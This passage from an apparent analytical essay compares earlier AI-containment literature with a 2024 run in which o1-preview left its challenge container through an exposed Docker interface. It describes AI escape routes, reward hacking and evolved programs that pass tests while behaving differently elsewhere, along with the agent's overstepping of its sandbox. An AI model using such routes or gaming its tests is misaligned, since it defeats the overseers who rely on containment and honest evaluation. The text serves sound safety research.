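| Yudkowsky | A gatekeeper who decides to release the AI | No, OpenAI mentioned no such person |
| Chalmers | Observers whom the AI influences, or a way out left in its world | Only the second |
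| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | Answers that influence the people who asked for them | No, the model acted through tools |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | A judge who must decide whether any given program is harmful | No, closing the interface required no such judgement |

Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind a more capable adversary than o1-preview, which had low hacking scores. The model also did not need a covert channel, because the interface it used was built for communication.

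Defenders of the older texts can reply that this comparison misses their purpose, which was to show that even a good box fails. If a superintelligence can escape the best prison people can build, it can also escape one with an unlocked door, so the argument already covers poor boxes. There was no need to list every bad lock, and Yudkowsky's remark about the janitor shows that he knew bad locks existed.

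The reply is right about a superintelligence in a bad box, but the 2024 run involved a worse box and a much weaker system than the imagined cases. Even if a superintelligence could escape any box, it wouldn't follow that a weaker system could. To cover the 2024 run, the argument needs two more premises, that people who build boxes often leave them insecure and that even mediocre systems will test for weaknesses. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out.

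Someone who took the AI-box experiment seriously might have trained the gatekeepers, required several of them to agree, or given up on boxes and worked on the system's goals. None of these measures would have closed the Docker interface. A reader of Lampson might have listed every program the model could contact and asked whether each was safe to expose, which could have caught the mistake. Among writing after 1973, Babcock and colleagues' work on the software that forms the box comes closest to this approach.

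## Escape through software faults: the container papers of 2016 and 2017

James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy moved the discussion from the gatekeeper to the box's software. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they saw encouraging progress against persuasion, thanks to Yampolskiy's narrow communication channels, but wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. Their first attempt at this work was *The AGI Containment Problem*, which they revised between April and July 2016 and also presented as a talk.

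Babcock and colleagues thought the older proposals were impractical, because a project with competitors would hardly accept a machine that could give only a few yes-or-no answers. They asked whether less restrictive measures could still reduce the risk. They wanted a container for testing systems that nobody yet understood, and did not expect it to hold a superintelligence forever.

### The Mario player

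The 2016 paper's main example is a system that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers*. The system is as capable as one of the smartest humans, and its only aim is a high score. It starts with running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows. Some of its discoveries are programming errors, which it has no reason to treat differently from the rest of the game. The paper describes these errors as being as much a part of the system's world as electricity is of ours.

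Human players had already used such errors to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. A player who can run code can write any number into the memory that holds the score. According to the paper, that field has four bytes, or 32 bits. If one bit records the sign, the highest possible score is

2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

The system might stop there, but a further detail in the paper gives it a reason to continue. In research, such games usually run in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. One research platform, the Arcade Learning Environment for Atari games, converts the score from the console's memory into a wider number before passing it to the AI. If the Mario player received its score this way, as an eight-byte number, the maximum would be 2^63 − 1, about 4.3 billion times higher. No value in the console's four bytes can produce that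 score. The system would have to change the wider number in the host computer's memory, so it would look for a flaw that let it run code on the host.

By then it would have broken out of two restricted environments and earned an enormous reward each time. Its next actions would depend on how the server was configured. It might discover humanity, the internet and "other games of Mario suffering from low scores".

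The example explains how a system could escape without hostility or a wish for freedom, but its last step is weaker than the others. The eight-byte number also has a maximum, and once the system reaches it, its own score gives it no reason to go further. The other games would matter only to a system whose goal included games it was not playing. Babcock and colleagues allow that the outcome could be harmless. In the 2024 exercise, o1-preview could earn nothing beyond the flag, so there was no similar series of rising rewards.

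Later writers used the same trick in *Super Mario* mainly to illustrate reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cites it to argue that a workable hack becomes more likely as agents and their available strategies grow more complex. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) classes it as reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward rather than exploiting a badly chosen reward.

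*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the score as a tripwire. If an AI scores far higher than expected, its developers can assume that it has broken containment and shut it down. This would catch the Mario player at its first two-billion-point game, but it would have missed the 2024 run because that run ended with a genuine flag.

### What a system under test would want

Babcock and colleagues also list subgoals that they expect from many different systems under test:

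- keeping similar systems in existence, so that its goals might still be met
- passing the tests, even tests for a property it lacks
- taking control of the test environment, to gain information and leverage
- influencing the outside world, for example by copying itself to other computers
- finding any security vulnerabilities that would make these things possible.

Most of these come with a condition. For example, a system would want to pass only if it knew that it was being tested.

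Two items describe the 2024 run well. The model tried to pass the test, and it took control of part of the test environment to get information, the flag. In the April version, Babcock and colleagues mentioned taking control without giving a reason, so the revision fits the run better. OpenAI reported nothing that resembles copying or self-preservation, and the model did not need to exploit a vulnerability.

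The match on passing is weak evidence of emerging subgoals, because OpenAI had told the model to find the flag. The match on taking control is stronger evidence, because that was not part of the assignment.

### Requirements and layers

The paper defines a container as an addition to the software beneath an AI system that stops the system from breaking its developers' assumptions. It sets six requirements:

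- The container blocks unintended channels in or out, including radio interference, deleted files still on a disk and anything stored between tests.
- The system cannot control the logs and debugging information that researchers read.
- Reliable checks shut the system down if it leaves part of its containment or explores where it should not. The system can neither remove these checks nor inspect them in detail.
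- Researchers can repeat a run exactly and study what went wrong.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- Experiments on the same hardware cannot pass information to one another.

These requirements specify what a container must achieve, whatever causes a failure, so the first covers misconfiguration as well as software flaws. The exposed Docker interface violated it. The third would have applied to the model's network scan. The second fits oddly, because Babcock and colleagues feared that a system might falsify its records, whereas o1-preview used a container's log to obtain the flag.

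Since any component might have a flaw, the authors propose several layers of defence. An agent should be able to attack an outer layer only after breaching the layers inside it, and alarms in the outer layers should give developers time to stop it. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaching each of three layers, and the breaches are independent, its chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. An opening that lets it skip two layers raises that chance to one in ten.

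Babcock and colleagues say such shortcuts reduce the effective depth of the system. Their examples are outputs that give an AI much higher-level control. The Docker interface was a similar shortcut. It belonged to the host, which a program should have been able to reach only after the container was broken, but a program on the container network could contact it directly.

The paper's diagram of a sample system makes this kind of mistake easy to overlook. Its arrows show how an attack could move from one layer to another, and their labels give the class of vulnerability each move requires. Someone who checked a real installation this way would look for defects in each barrier and might miss an interface that worked as its makers intended.

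The talk comes closer to the situation of the 2024 agent. On a slide about how an AI might come to run code, Babcock and colleagues list "intentionally-given permission" first. The Mario player has to break the game before it can run code, whereas an agent like the one in 2024 has permission from the start because it works by issuing commands.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

The 2016 paper sorts containment measures into three levels by how much they burden developers, and the *Guidelines* add most of the examples.

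| Level | Cost to developers | Examples | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes, an off switch within reach | Research that still needs breakthroughs to reach human level |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Extra outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware, no build-up of knowledge about the researchers between runs | Systems that may be at human level |
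| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computing on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Superintelligence |

The burden of containment determines which measures people will use. According to the *Guidelines*, a team in a race would fall behind if it adopted heavy containment. Turchin later listed the price and complexity of boxing among the reasons containment can fail.

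Babcock and colleagues thought that the research of 2016 needed only light containment and that nothing heavier was likely to be adopted. The public parts of OpenAI's 2024 set-up, containers inside a virtual machine, are light containment. OpenAI had therefore chosen roughly what the paper recommended for a system well short of human ability. The failure came from a mistake in configuring the containment, and a heavier measure could have had the same mistake.

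### Careless connections

The passages that most resemble later events are short, and most of them concern the developers' convenience. Babcock and colleagues warn that an air gap, or physical disconnection, is harder to achieve than it sounds, partly because developers "may create unintended connections to work around technical problems". A cable or open port that solved an earlier problem may still be there when the dangerous test begins.

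The slides go further and say that developers are unlikely to use air gaps at all. They advise readers to "expect all AGI experiments to be done on network-connected computers", because developers need to get work done. The likely compromise is a router that limits which machines can exchange messages with the AI. Laboratories had similar arrangements in 2026, when they relied on network controls to keep connected agents away from the internet. In the cases Anthropic disclosed, the controls were not what people believed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access.

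According to the *Guidelines*, a container might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would "break something security-critical to work around a limitation". Two likely causes are that the container does not work with the researchers' usual tools and that it is too annoying to configure. The *Guidelines* also expected advanced systems to run on many linked computers, for which existing sandboxes would need considerable configuration "performed with great care". A caption elsewhere in the paper states that user error can negate most defences.

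The authors thus knew that settings mattered and planned work on them. In the 2016 paper, they call for someone to assemble containers from existing software and document the configuration that makes them secure. In the slides, they suggest automating that configuration, which would remove some opportunities for human error.

The 2024 episode would closely match the passage in the 2016 paper only if an engineer opened the Docker interface to get around a technical problem. OpenAI did not explain why the interface was open, and an engineer may instead have left it open without noticing.

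### A stronger system and a harder exit

The container papers mostly describe a more capable AI than the 2024 model, which was a weak hacker and got out of the containers through a documented interface. The Mario player is as intelligent as the most intelligent people, and the 2016 paper describes a significant risk, especially if a system can find novel vulnerabilities. According to the *Guidelines*, an AI with strong planning and hacking abilities might escape through security flaws, and one with strong technological ability might find surprising side channels.

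The slides focus on text that hijacks the terminal displaying it, memory accesses that flip neighbouring bits, and radio signals sent from a computer's memory to a modified phone. They also discuss graphics processors at length, because their control software is enormous and interacts badly with virtual machines. These are all real technical problems, and exploiting them takes more skill than calling an interface that accepts requests.

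The *Guidelines* mention that "less powerful AGIs" may also pose a risk of escape, against which light containment would help. But even these are general intelligences, and the paper doesn't explain how a mediocre one would get out. The OpenAI models of July 2026, which exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, are much closer than o1-preview to what the *Guidelines* mainly anticipate.

A defender could say that a container built to stop a highly capable AI would also stop a weaker one. This defence is stronger here than it was for the literature on persuasion, because a team that met the 2016 requirements would have closed the Docker interface. Babcock and colleagues also proposed exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI's place in the container and sees what is possible. Such an exercise might well have found the fault too, since a competent researcher on that network would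 probably have scanned it, as the model did.

Others have since built similar automated tests. *SandboxEval* (2025) checks whether environments for assessing language models can safely run untrusted code. The UK AI Security Institute developed SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape scenarios that run inside a second, hardened virtual machine. The scenarios range from chains of kernel flaws to simple misconfigurations, such as an exposed Docker socket (the local connection point for the Docker API).

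### Other warnings from before 2024

A search of earlier writing found no text that singles out an exposed administration interface as a way for an AI agent to escape, though it may have missed some, particularly in forum posts and internal documents. Several texts come close, and the closest were written by people who run software rather than people speculating about superintelligence.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a sandbox that OpenAI used for programs written by a model. The paper notes that Docker-style containers can share resources with their host, so a malicious container could compromise the host. OpenAI therefore put an extra barrier between the containers and the host. It also protected neighbouring machines and services with firewall rules that blocked every connection not needed to control the experiment. A similar rule around the Docker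 interface would have closed the opening in 2024. The 2021 paper considered faulty or malicious code, but did not describe an agent that explores its environment when its task fails.

The nearest match is GCVE's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of software faults about Auto-GPT, an experimental application that used GPT-4 as an agent. One way of starting the program used container settings that lacked a protection, so malicious code inside the container could gain control of the host. According to OSV's record of the same fault, also titled *CVE-2023-37273*, version 0.4.3 fixed it. Again, the danger described is that somebody gets the agent to run hostile code, and the agent itself has no reason to leave.

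Texts about AI risk were less specific. In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) argued that safeguards developed separately can leave uncontrolled gaps through which an AI might leak. This description fits an opening between a container and its host, but they named no setting or service. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives two examples of how a model might break out of its local environment, by exploiting a vulnerability in the underlying system or by suborning an engineer. The forum post *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* defines a box as a collection of failsafes, and an escape as the breach of all of them before the team notices. It allows for a "trivial box" with no failsafes, which is different from a box whose owners wrongly believe its failsafe is working.

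In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a company trains a system called HQU on many tasks, some of which involve using websites. The company has a sandbox, but it grants HQU live internet access because it wants more variety than it could host itself. HQU finds a badly written website, breaks in through a very common kind of flaw and copies itself to the remote machine. It does so because it expects a huge reward from seizing control of the computers that set its reward.

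The agent therefore escapes through access that the company granted on purpose and a flaw in somebody else's software. The researcher wakes in the night wondering whether he configured the run correctly, but this has nothing to do with the escape. The closest parallel in 2026 is the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which testers had also deliberately connected the model to the internet. Poor supervision is a clearer problem in the story. The alarms for outgoing data don't go off while about 50 terabytes leave, and nobody is watching at three in the morning. The company has no auditor, and the episode ends with a reward of zero.

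### Grading the passages

The table applies the four grades of forecast to these texts. A grade measures how specific a passage is, so a passage with a high grade can still describe the 2024 run inaccurately.

| Passage | Way out | Grade | Fit with the 2024 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario player (2016) | Bugs in the game and then in the host, for a higher score | 4 | Good on the motive, poor on the opening |
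| List of subgoals (2016) | Vulnerabilities, where they exist | 2 | Good on passing the test and taking control |
| Unintended connections (2016) | A link that developers made for convenience | 3 | Possibly good, since nobody has said why the interface was open |
| Networked experiments (slides) | None stated | None | Good on the set-up |
| Researcher breaks a safeguard (2017) | A defence that its own users disabled | 3 | Possibly good, for the same reason |
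| User error (2017) | Any mistake | 1 | Good, but almost any accident would fit |
| OpenAI's code sandbox (2021) | A malicious container that attacks its host or neighbours | 3 | Fairly good on the route, poor on the motive |
| Pittman and colleagues (2018) | Gaps between separate safeguards | 1 | Loose |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) | A vulnerability or a suborned engineer | 1 | Poor |
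| Branwen's story (2022) | Granted internet access and a flawed website, for reward | 4 | Poor on the opening |
| Auto-GPT entry (2023) | A wrong container setting | 3 | Good on the kind of opening, poor on the motive |

Some of these grades are generous. The remark about unintended connections is half a sentence in a passage on why air gaps are difficult. It mentions the connection but never states that an AI would find and use it, so a strict reader could refuse it any grade. The same reader could object that the Mario example is full of "might" and "could", and that Branwen offered his story as an aid to the imagination. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* names two routes but gets only the lowest grade, because it gives them as examples of a dangerous ability and does not claim that either is likely.

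In the two texts with the highest grade, the system has a reward to pursue and exploits a software flaw. The texts that mention careless settings or connections give the agent no reason to use them. Combining the Mario player's motive with the developers' forgotten connection would have produced a scenario very close to the 2024 run. Both ideas appear in the same paper by Babcock and colleagues, four sections apart.

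## Learning systems that exploited flaws in games and simulators

The Mario player was imaginary, but by 2016 researchers had been observing similar behaviour in real programs for more than thirty years. These programs earned high scores by exploiting faults in games, simulators and test equipment. None had the goal of escaping, and most were far too simple to have such a goal.

### How a search finds a fault

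Most of the cases involve evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as circuit designs or short programs, and scores each one with a fitness function. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops most of the others and repeats the cycle, often for many generations. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

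Both methods try many behaviours and keep whatever raises the score. Neither checks why a behaviour scored well, so exploiting a fault counts as much as real skill. Suppose an error in a swimming simulator gives a creature free energy when it twitches, and one random change in 10,000 produces a twitch. A search that tries a million changes will produce about a hundred twitching creatures. They will outpace the ordinary swimmers, so the algorithm will copy them, and their descendants will twitch better. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures. His simulator accumulated small errors during fast movements, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching.

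### The intended objective and the measured one

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, and they assumed a high score would reflect good racing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

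Let *U*(*b*) be how well a behaviour *b* serves the designers' purpose, and let *M*(*b*) be the score it receives. The table gives invented numbers for the boat race.

| Behaviour | Intended objective *U* | Measured objective *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Runs aground near the start | 1 | 10 |
| Finishes slowly | 6 | 80 |
| Finishes fast | 10 | 100 |
| Circles in the lagoon and never finishes | 0 | 120 |

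In the first three rows, *M* ranks the behaviours correctly, so a designer who had seen only those rows would trust the score. But the search optimises for *M*, and circling has the highest *M* and the lowest *U* in the table.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a measured objective unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true one. This is a very strict condition. Suppose the boat circles with probability *p* and otherwise finishes fast. Then

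expected *M* = 100 + 20*p* and expected *U* = 10 − 10*p*,

so every increase in *p* improves the score and harms the race. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any such random mixture, the measured objective is unhackable only when one of the two functions is constant, which means that it rates all behaviours as equally good. The proof shows that a harmful improvement exists somewhere, but a particular search may never reach it.

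*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as pursuing a score in a way that makes a system worse at the true objective and takes it outside the familiar range of behaviour in which the score is reliable. Laidlaw's remedy is to pursue the score while staying close to the familiar behaviour, which in the table would mean staying in the first three rows.

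### EURISKO

The oldest case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. It gave each rule a worth between 0 and 1000 that reflected how useful the rule had been. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program wrote quickly reached 999. He examined the rule and could not see what made it so good. He eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

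The trick was hard to prevent because the rules could access all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This layer was a kind of security boundary, but Lenat added it after the trick had appeared, and it was there to protect the program's scoring from its own rules, not to protect anything outside the program.

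EURISKO also exploited loopholes when Lenat wanted it to. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament for a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. One rule reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten when the crew took a hit. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Its 96 mostly small ships beat fleets of about 20 large ones. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win, because he had regularly weeded out the program's bad ideas.

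Whether the fleet was a hack depends on whose intention counts. Lenat wanted to win, so *M* and *U* were the same for him, but they differed for the game's designers, who had tried to model a plausible battle. The 2024 run is similarly ambiguous, since a player in a hacking contest is supposed to look for loopholes.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Layzell used ten transistors connected by programmable switches and set a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started.

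Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits earned high scores without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals apparently stayed steady enough to score well during the two milliseconds when the equipment sampled the output.

Some other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Others stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell concluded that an unconstrained search on real hardware may exploit any physical property, anywhere in the environment, that affects the circuit.

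In containment terms, the radio signal was an unintended channel into the system, which Babcock and colleagues' first requirement would have ruled out. But the signal didn't bypass a barrier, because Layzell had deliberately left the search unconstrained and had not tried to shield the circuit from the room.

### Programs that interfered with their own tests

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in digital evolution. Several involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, but the programs were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran. With the correct output gone, the scoring code gave perfect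 scores to that candidate and others.

When GenProg had to repair a sorting program, one of its solutions always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as correctly sorted. In the terms of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, this was reward gaming, because the scoring process worked as written but rewarded the wrong thing. Deleting the files was reward tampering, because it damaged the scoring process itself.

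Of these cases, the deletion is the most similar to the exposed Docker interface in 2024, because both were partly failures of access control. A candidate program had no need to delete the files that held the answers, and a file permission could have prevented it. But the researchers had probably never thought of their candidates as something to keep out.

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms that copy themselves and tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again, because Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs, but some organisms evolved to use their speed-enhancing tricks only part of the time,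 which gave them a chance of passing the test.

The organisms were short programs that could not have known they were being tested, although we would call the same behavior deception in an employee. Selection removed those whose speed showed during testing and left the rest. An agent can therefore behave well under test and differently elsewhere without understanding that it is being tested.

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers to move a simulated robot arm to a target when evolution began taking five times as long as before. A bug in a new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The controllers had learned to swing the elbow away and whip it back, which turned the whole robot by inertia. As in the 2024 hacking exercise, an accident blocked the intended method and the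 system reached its goal another way. But the arm did what the researchers had asked, using only its own joints, and the workaround gave it no extra control over anything else.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Once the seeking began, the hiders gained a point at each step if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score.

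After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected progress to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surf" the box to the shelter. The simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the shelters but not the surfing.

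These researchers built the world and knew its rules but did not foresee this exploit. Predicting that agents will find some fault is much easier than predicting which one. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

In the hide-and-seek world, agents also lost 10 points if they went too far outside an 18-metre square. Without this penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, according to the trade site Packt Hub. The penalty discouraged leaving but did not prevent it, whereas a sandbox is supposed to contain an agent regardless of what it would gain by leaving. A hider gains two points for each step in which it is hidden instead of seen, so if the penalty applied only once, six extra steps in hiding would more than make up for it. If it applied at every step, leaving would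 never be worthwhile.

### From anecdotes to expectations

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei and colleagues used earlier cases, including the radio circuit, to argue that an error is just part of the environment to the agent, as Babcock and colleagues did with the Mario player. They expected reward hacking to increase as agents and environments became more complex. They also warned that it could go undetected inside a larger system, and that an agent with an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop.

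OpenAI said in 2024 that better reasoning had made reward hacking more common. This fits the forecast, but it is weak confirmation without published rates. The 2016 paper reaches the second grade for reward hacking on the scale of forecasts used earlier, because it states a condition under which the behaviour becomes more likely. It does not predict that such an agent will leave a sandbox.

The paper proposes sandboxes, among other remedies, to isolate the agent from its reward signal, much as Lenat's protected code did. In another proposal, closer to the events of 2024, developers would deliberately leave some plausible vulnerabilities open as tripwires, monitor them and stop the agent if it used one. The exposed Docker interface would have made a good tripwire if someone had known about it and monitored it. Amodei and colleagues added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the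 trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent for gaining influence, even if it does nothing harmful with it. One possible measure is empowerment, roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over its future situation. An agent locked in a small room would gain empowerment if it had a key. By this standard, o1-preview gained empowerment when it reached the interface that controlled the host's containers, before it had used that interface. But the measure can miss large effects. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

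Victoria Krakovna and colleagues keep the best-known list of such cases. They call the behaviour specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the list as a widely used catalogue of dozens of real cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites it as evidence that agents learn to exploit bugs in their training environments. It adds that more capable systems might, for example, manipulate prices illegally if rewarded for making money on the stock market, or falsify data if rewarded for scientific findings.

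These cases show that learning systems exploit flaws, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, which excluded searches that simply learned the intended skill. They also warned about hindsight bias, since an exploit often looks obvious once someone has explained it. The cases also don't explain when and why reward hacking happens, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to the problem, describes the field as still lacking such an account.

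Lenat, Baker and colleagues, and Krakovna and colleagues mainly report what programs did. Bird and Layzell add a general claim about searches on real hardware, and Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking design choices. OpenAI's post on the boat race also presents its case as a sign of a wider problem. Of these texts, only *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* make expectations about future systems central to their arguments.

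### How well the cases fit the 2024 run

In the hacking exercise, *M* was whether the model returned the flag, and *U* was the skill it showed in exploiting a vulnerability. o1-preview got full marks on *M* by starting an altered copy of the container, but it showed almost none of *U*. The boat race had the same gap between *M* and *U*. The run was gaming rather than tampering, because the flag was genuine and the model did not alter the scoring.

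These older cases therefore match the motive better than the literature on persuasion does, because the systems used unintended faults simply to reach a goal. However, the scores in the older cases also shaped the systems, whereas the hacking exercise tested the model without training it. The model's persistence must have come from its instructions or from earlier training.

These cases resemble sandbox exploits less closely in where the fault lay. Most of the faults were inside a game, a simulator or a scoring program, where exploiting them could spoil an experiment but gave the system no access to anything its designers had tried to protect. A reader of these cases in 2023 could reasonably have expected an agent to cheat on a badly built test. To expect it to reach the host machine, the reader would also have had to assume that the barrier around the test would have an exploitable fault.

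The older systems also found their exploits without reasoning about them. The seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to discover surfing, and the radio circuit had no representation of radio. By contrast, o1-preview could reason about its failed connection, and it found another way to the flag in a single attempt. *AgentGarten* (2026) reruns hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent that can reason about what happened and revise its approach. This agent quickly arrived at strategies like those the 2019 agents had learned, without learning from scratch.

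This difference affects how much warning developers get. A blind search usually has to repeat an exploit many times to establish it, which gives them a chance to notice strange scores and fix the fault, as they did with GenProg. An agent that can reason about a fault may exploit it successfully the first time it finds it.

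## Why an agent probes its surroundings: general drives or a blocked task

A blind search tries every kind of behaviour and sometimes hits a fault by chance, but an agent that can reason about its situation chooses which machines to contact and which settings to test. Writers on AI risk explain such probing by arguing that access and resources help with almost any goal. Recent incidents suggest a narrower explanation, that the agent probes because it cannot finish its task and training has taught it to keep trying. If probing comes from blocked tasks, developers can prevent much of it by repairing their tests, but those repairs would not remove a general drive.

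### The argument for instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by arguing that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off and "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". The robot's only goal is to win at chess, but it can't win while it is switched off, and more computing power would help it win more games. Omohundro expected advanced systems of almost any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, preserve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

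Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He added that the survival of one particular copy may matter little to software that can duplicate itself. He also warned that knowing an agent has these aims does not make its behaviour easy to predict, because it may pursue them in ways people have not thought of.

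In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom restated the thesis and argued that an agent with a limited goal may not stop when it reaches it. He imagined an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check.

These arguments were informal until Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of them in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They measured the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

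POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next.

Suppose an agent can enter room A and stay there, or enter a corridor that leads to rooms B and C and stay in one of those. One room gives 1 point per step, another 2 and another 3. In four of the six ways to assign these rewards, the best room is off the corridor, so a patient agent should take the corridor. With *n* rooms off the corridor, the share of assignments that favor it is *n*/(*n* + 1). Being switched off resembles room A because it leaves the agent only one possible state, while staying on leaves many.

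Turner and colleagues considered every way of rearranging the rewards of any given reward function among the states. They showed that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

The theorem applies only if the environment is finite and the agent observes it fully and acts optimally. The results about long-run behaviour also require γ to be close to 1. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of optimal action. Neither result establishes which goals training will produce, because both count possible goals without measuring how often each one occurs in practice.

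This limits how much the theorem can explain about a hacking exercise, where the organisers reward only finding the flag. If the target is running and the agent can exploit it, controlling other machines earns no extra points. The theorem shows that keeping options open helps with most goals, but this agent has one specific goal, so explaining its behaviour requires knowing what is stopping it from reaching the flag.

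### When the permitted route is closed

Let *R* now be the reward for completing a task. The permitted route succeeds with probability *p*<sub>in</sub> and costs *c*<sub>in</sub> in effort. A route outside the permitted area succeeds with probability *p*<sub>out</sub> and costs *c*<sub>out</sub>, which includes any penalty the agent expects. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers the outside route when

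*p*<sub>out</sub>*R* − *c*<sub>out</sub> > *p*<sub>in</sub>*R* − *c*<sub>in</sub>.

If the permitted route cannot succeed, *p*<sub>in</sub> is zero and trying it only wastes effort. Stopping has a value of zero. Any outside route with *p*<sub>out</sub>*R* > *c*<sub>out</sub> is then better for the agent than trying the permitted route or stopping.

For example, suppose success earns a reward of 100 and trying either route subtracts 1. If the target works and the agent can exploit it half the time, the permitted route is worth 49 on average. An outside route with a 2% chance of success is worth 1, so the agent should ignore it. If the target is down, the permitted route is worth −1, and the outside route becomes the best choice even though its chance of success and its reward haven't changed.

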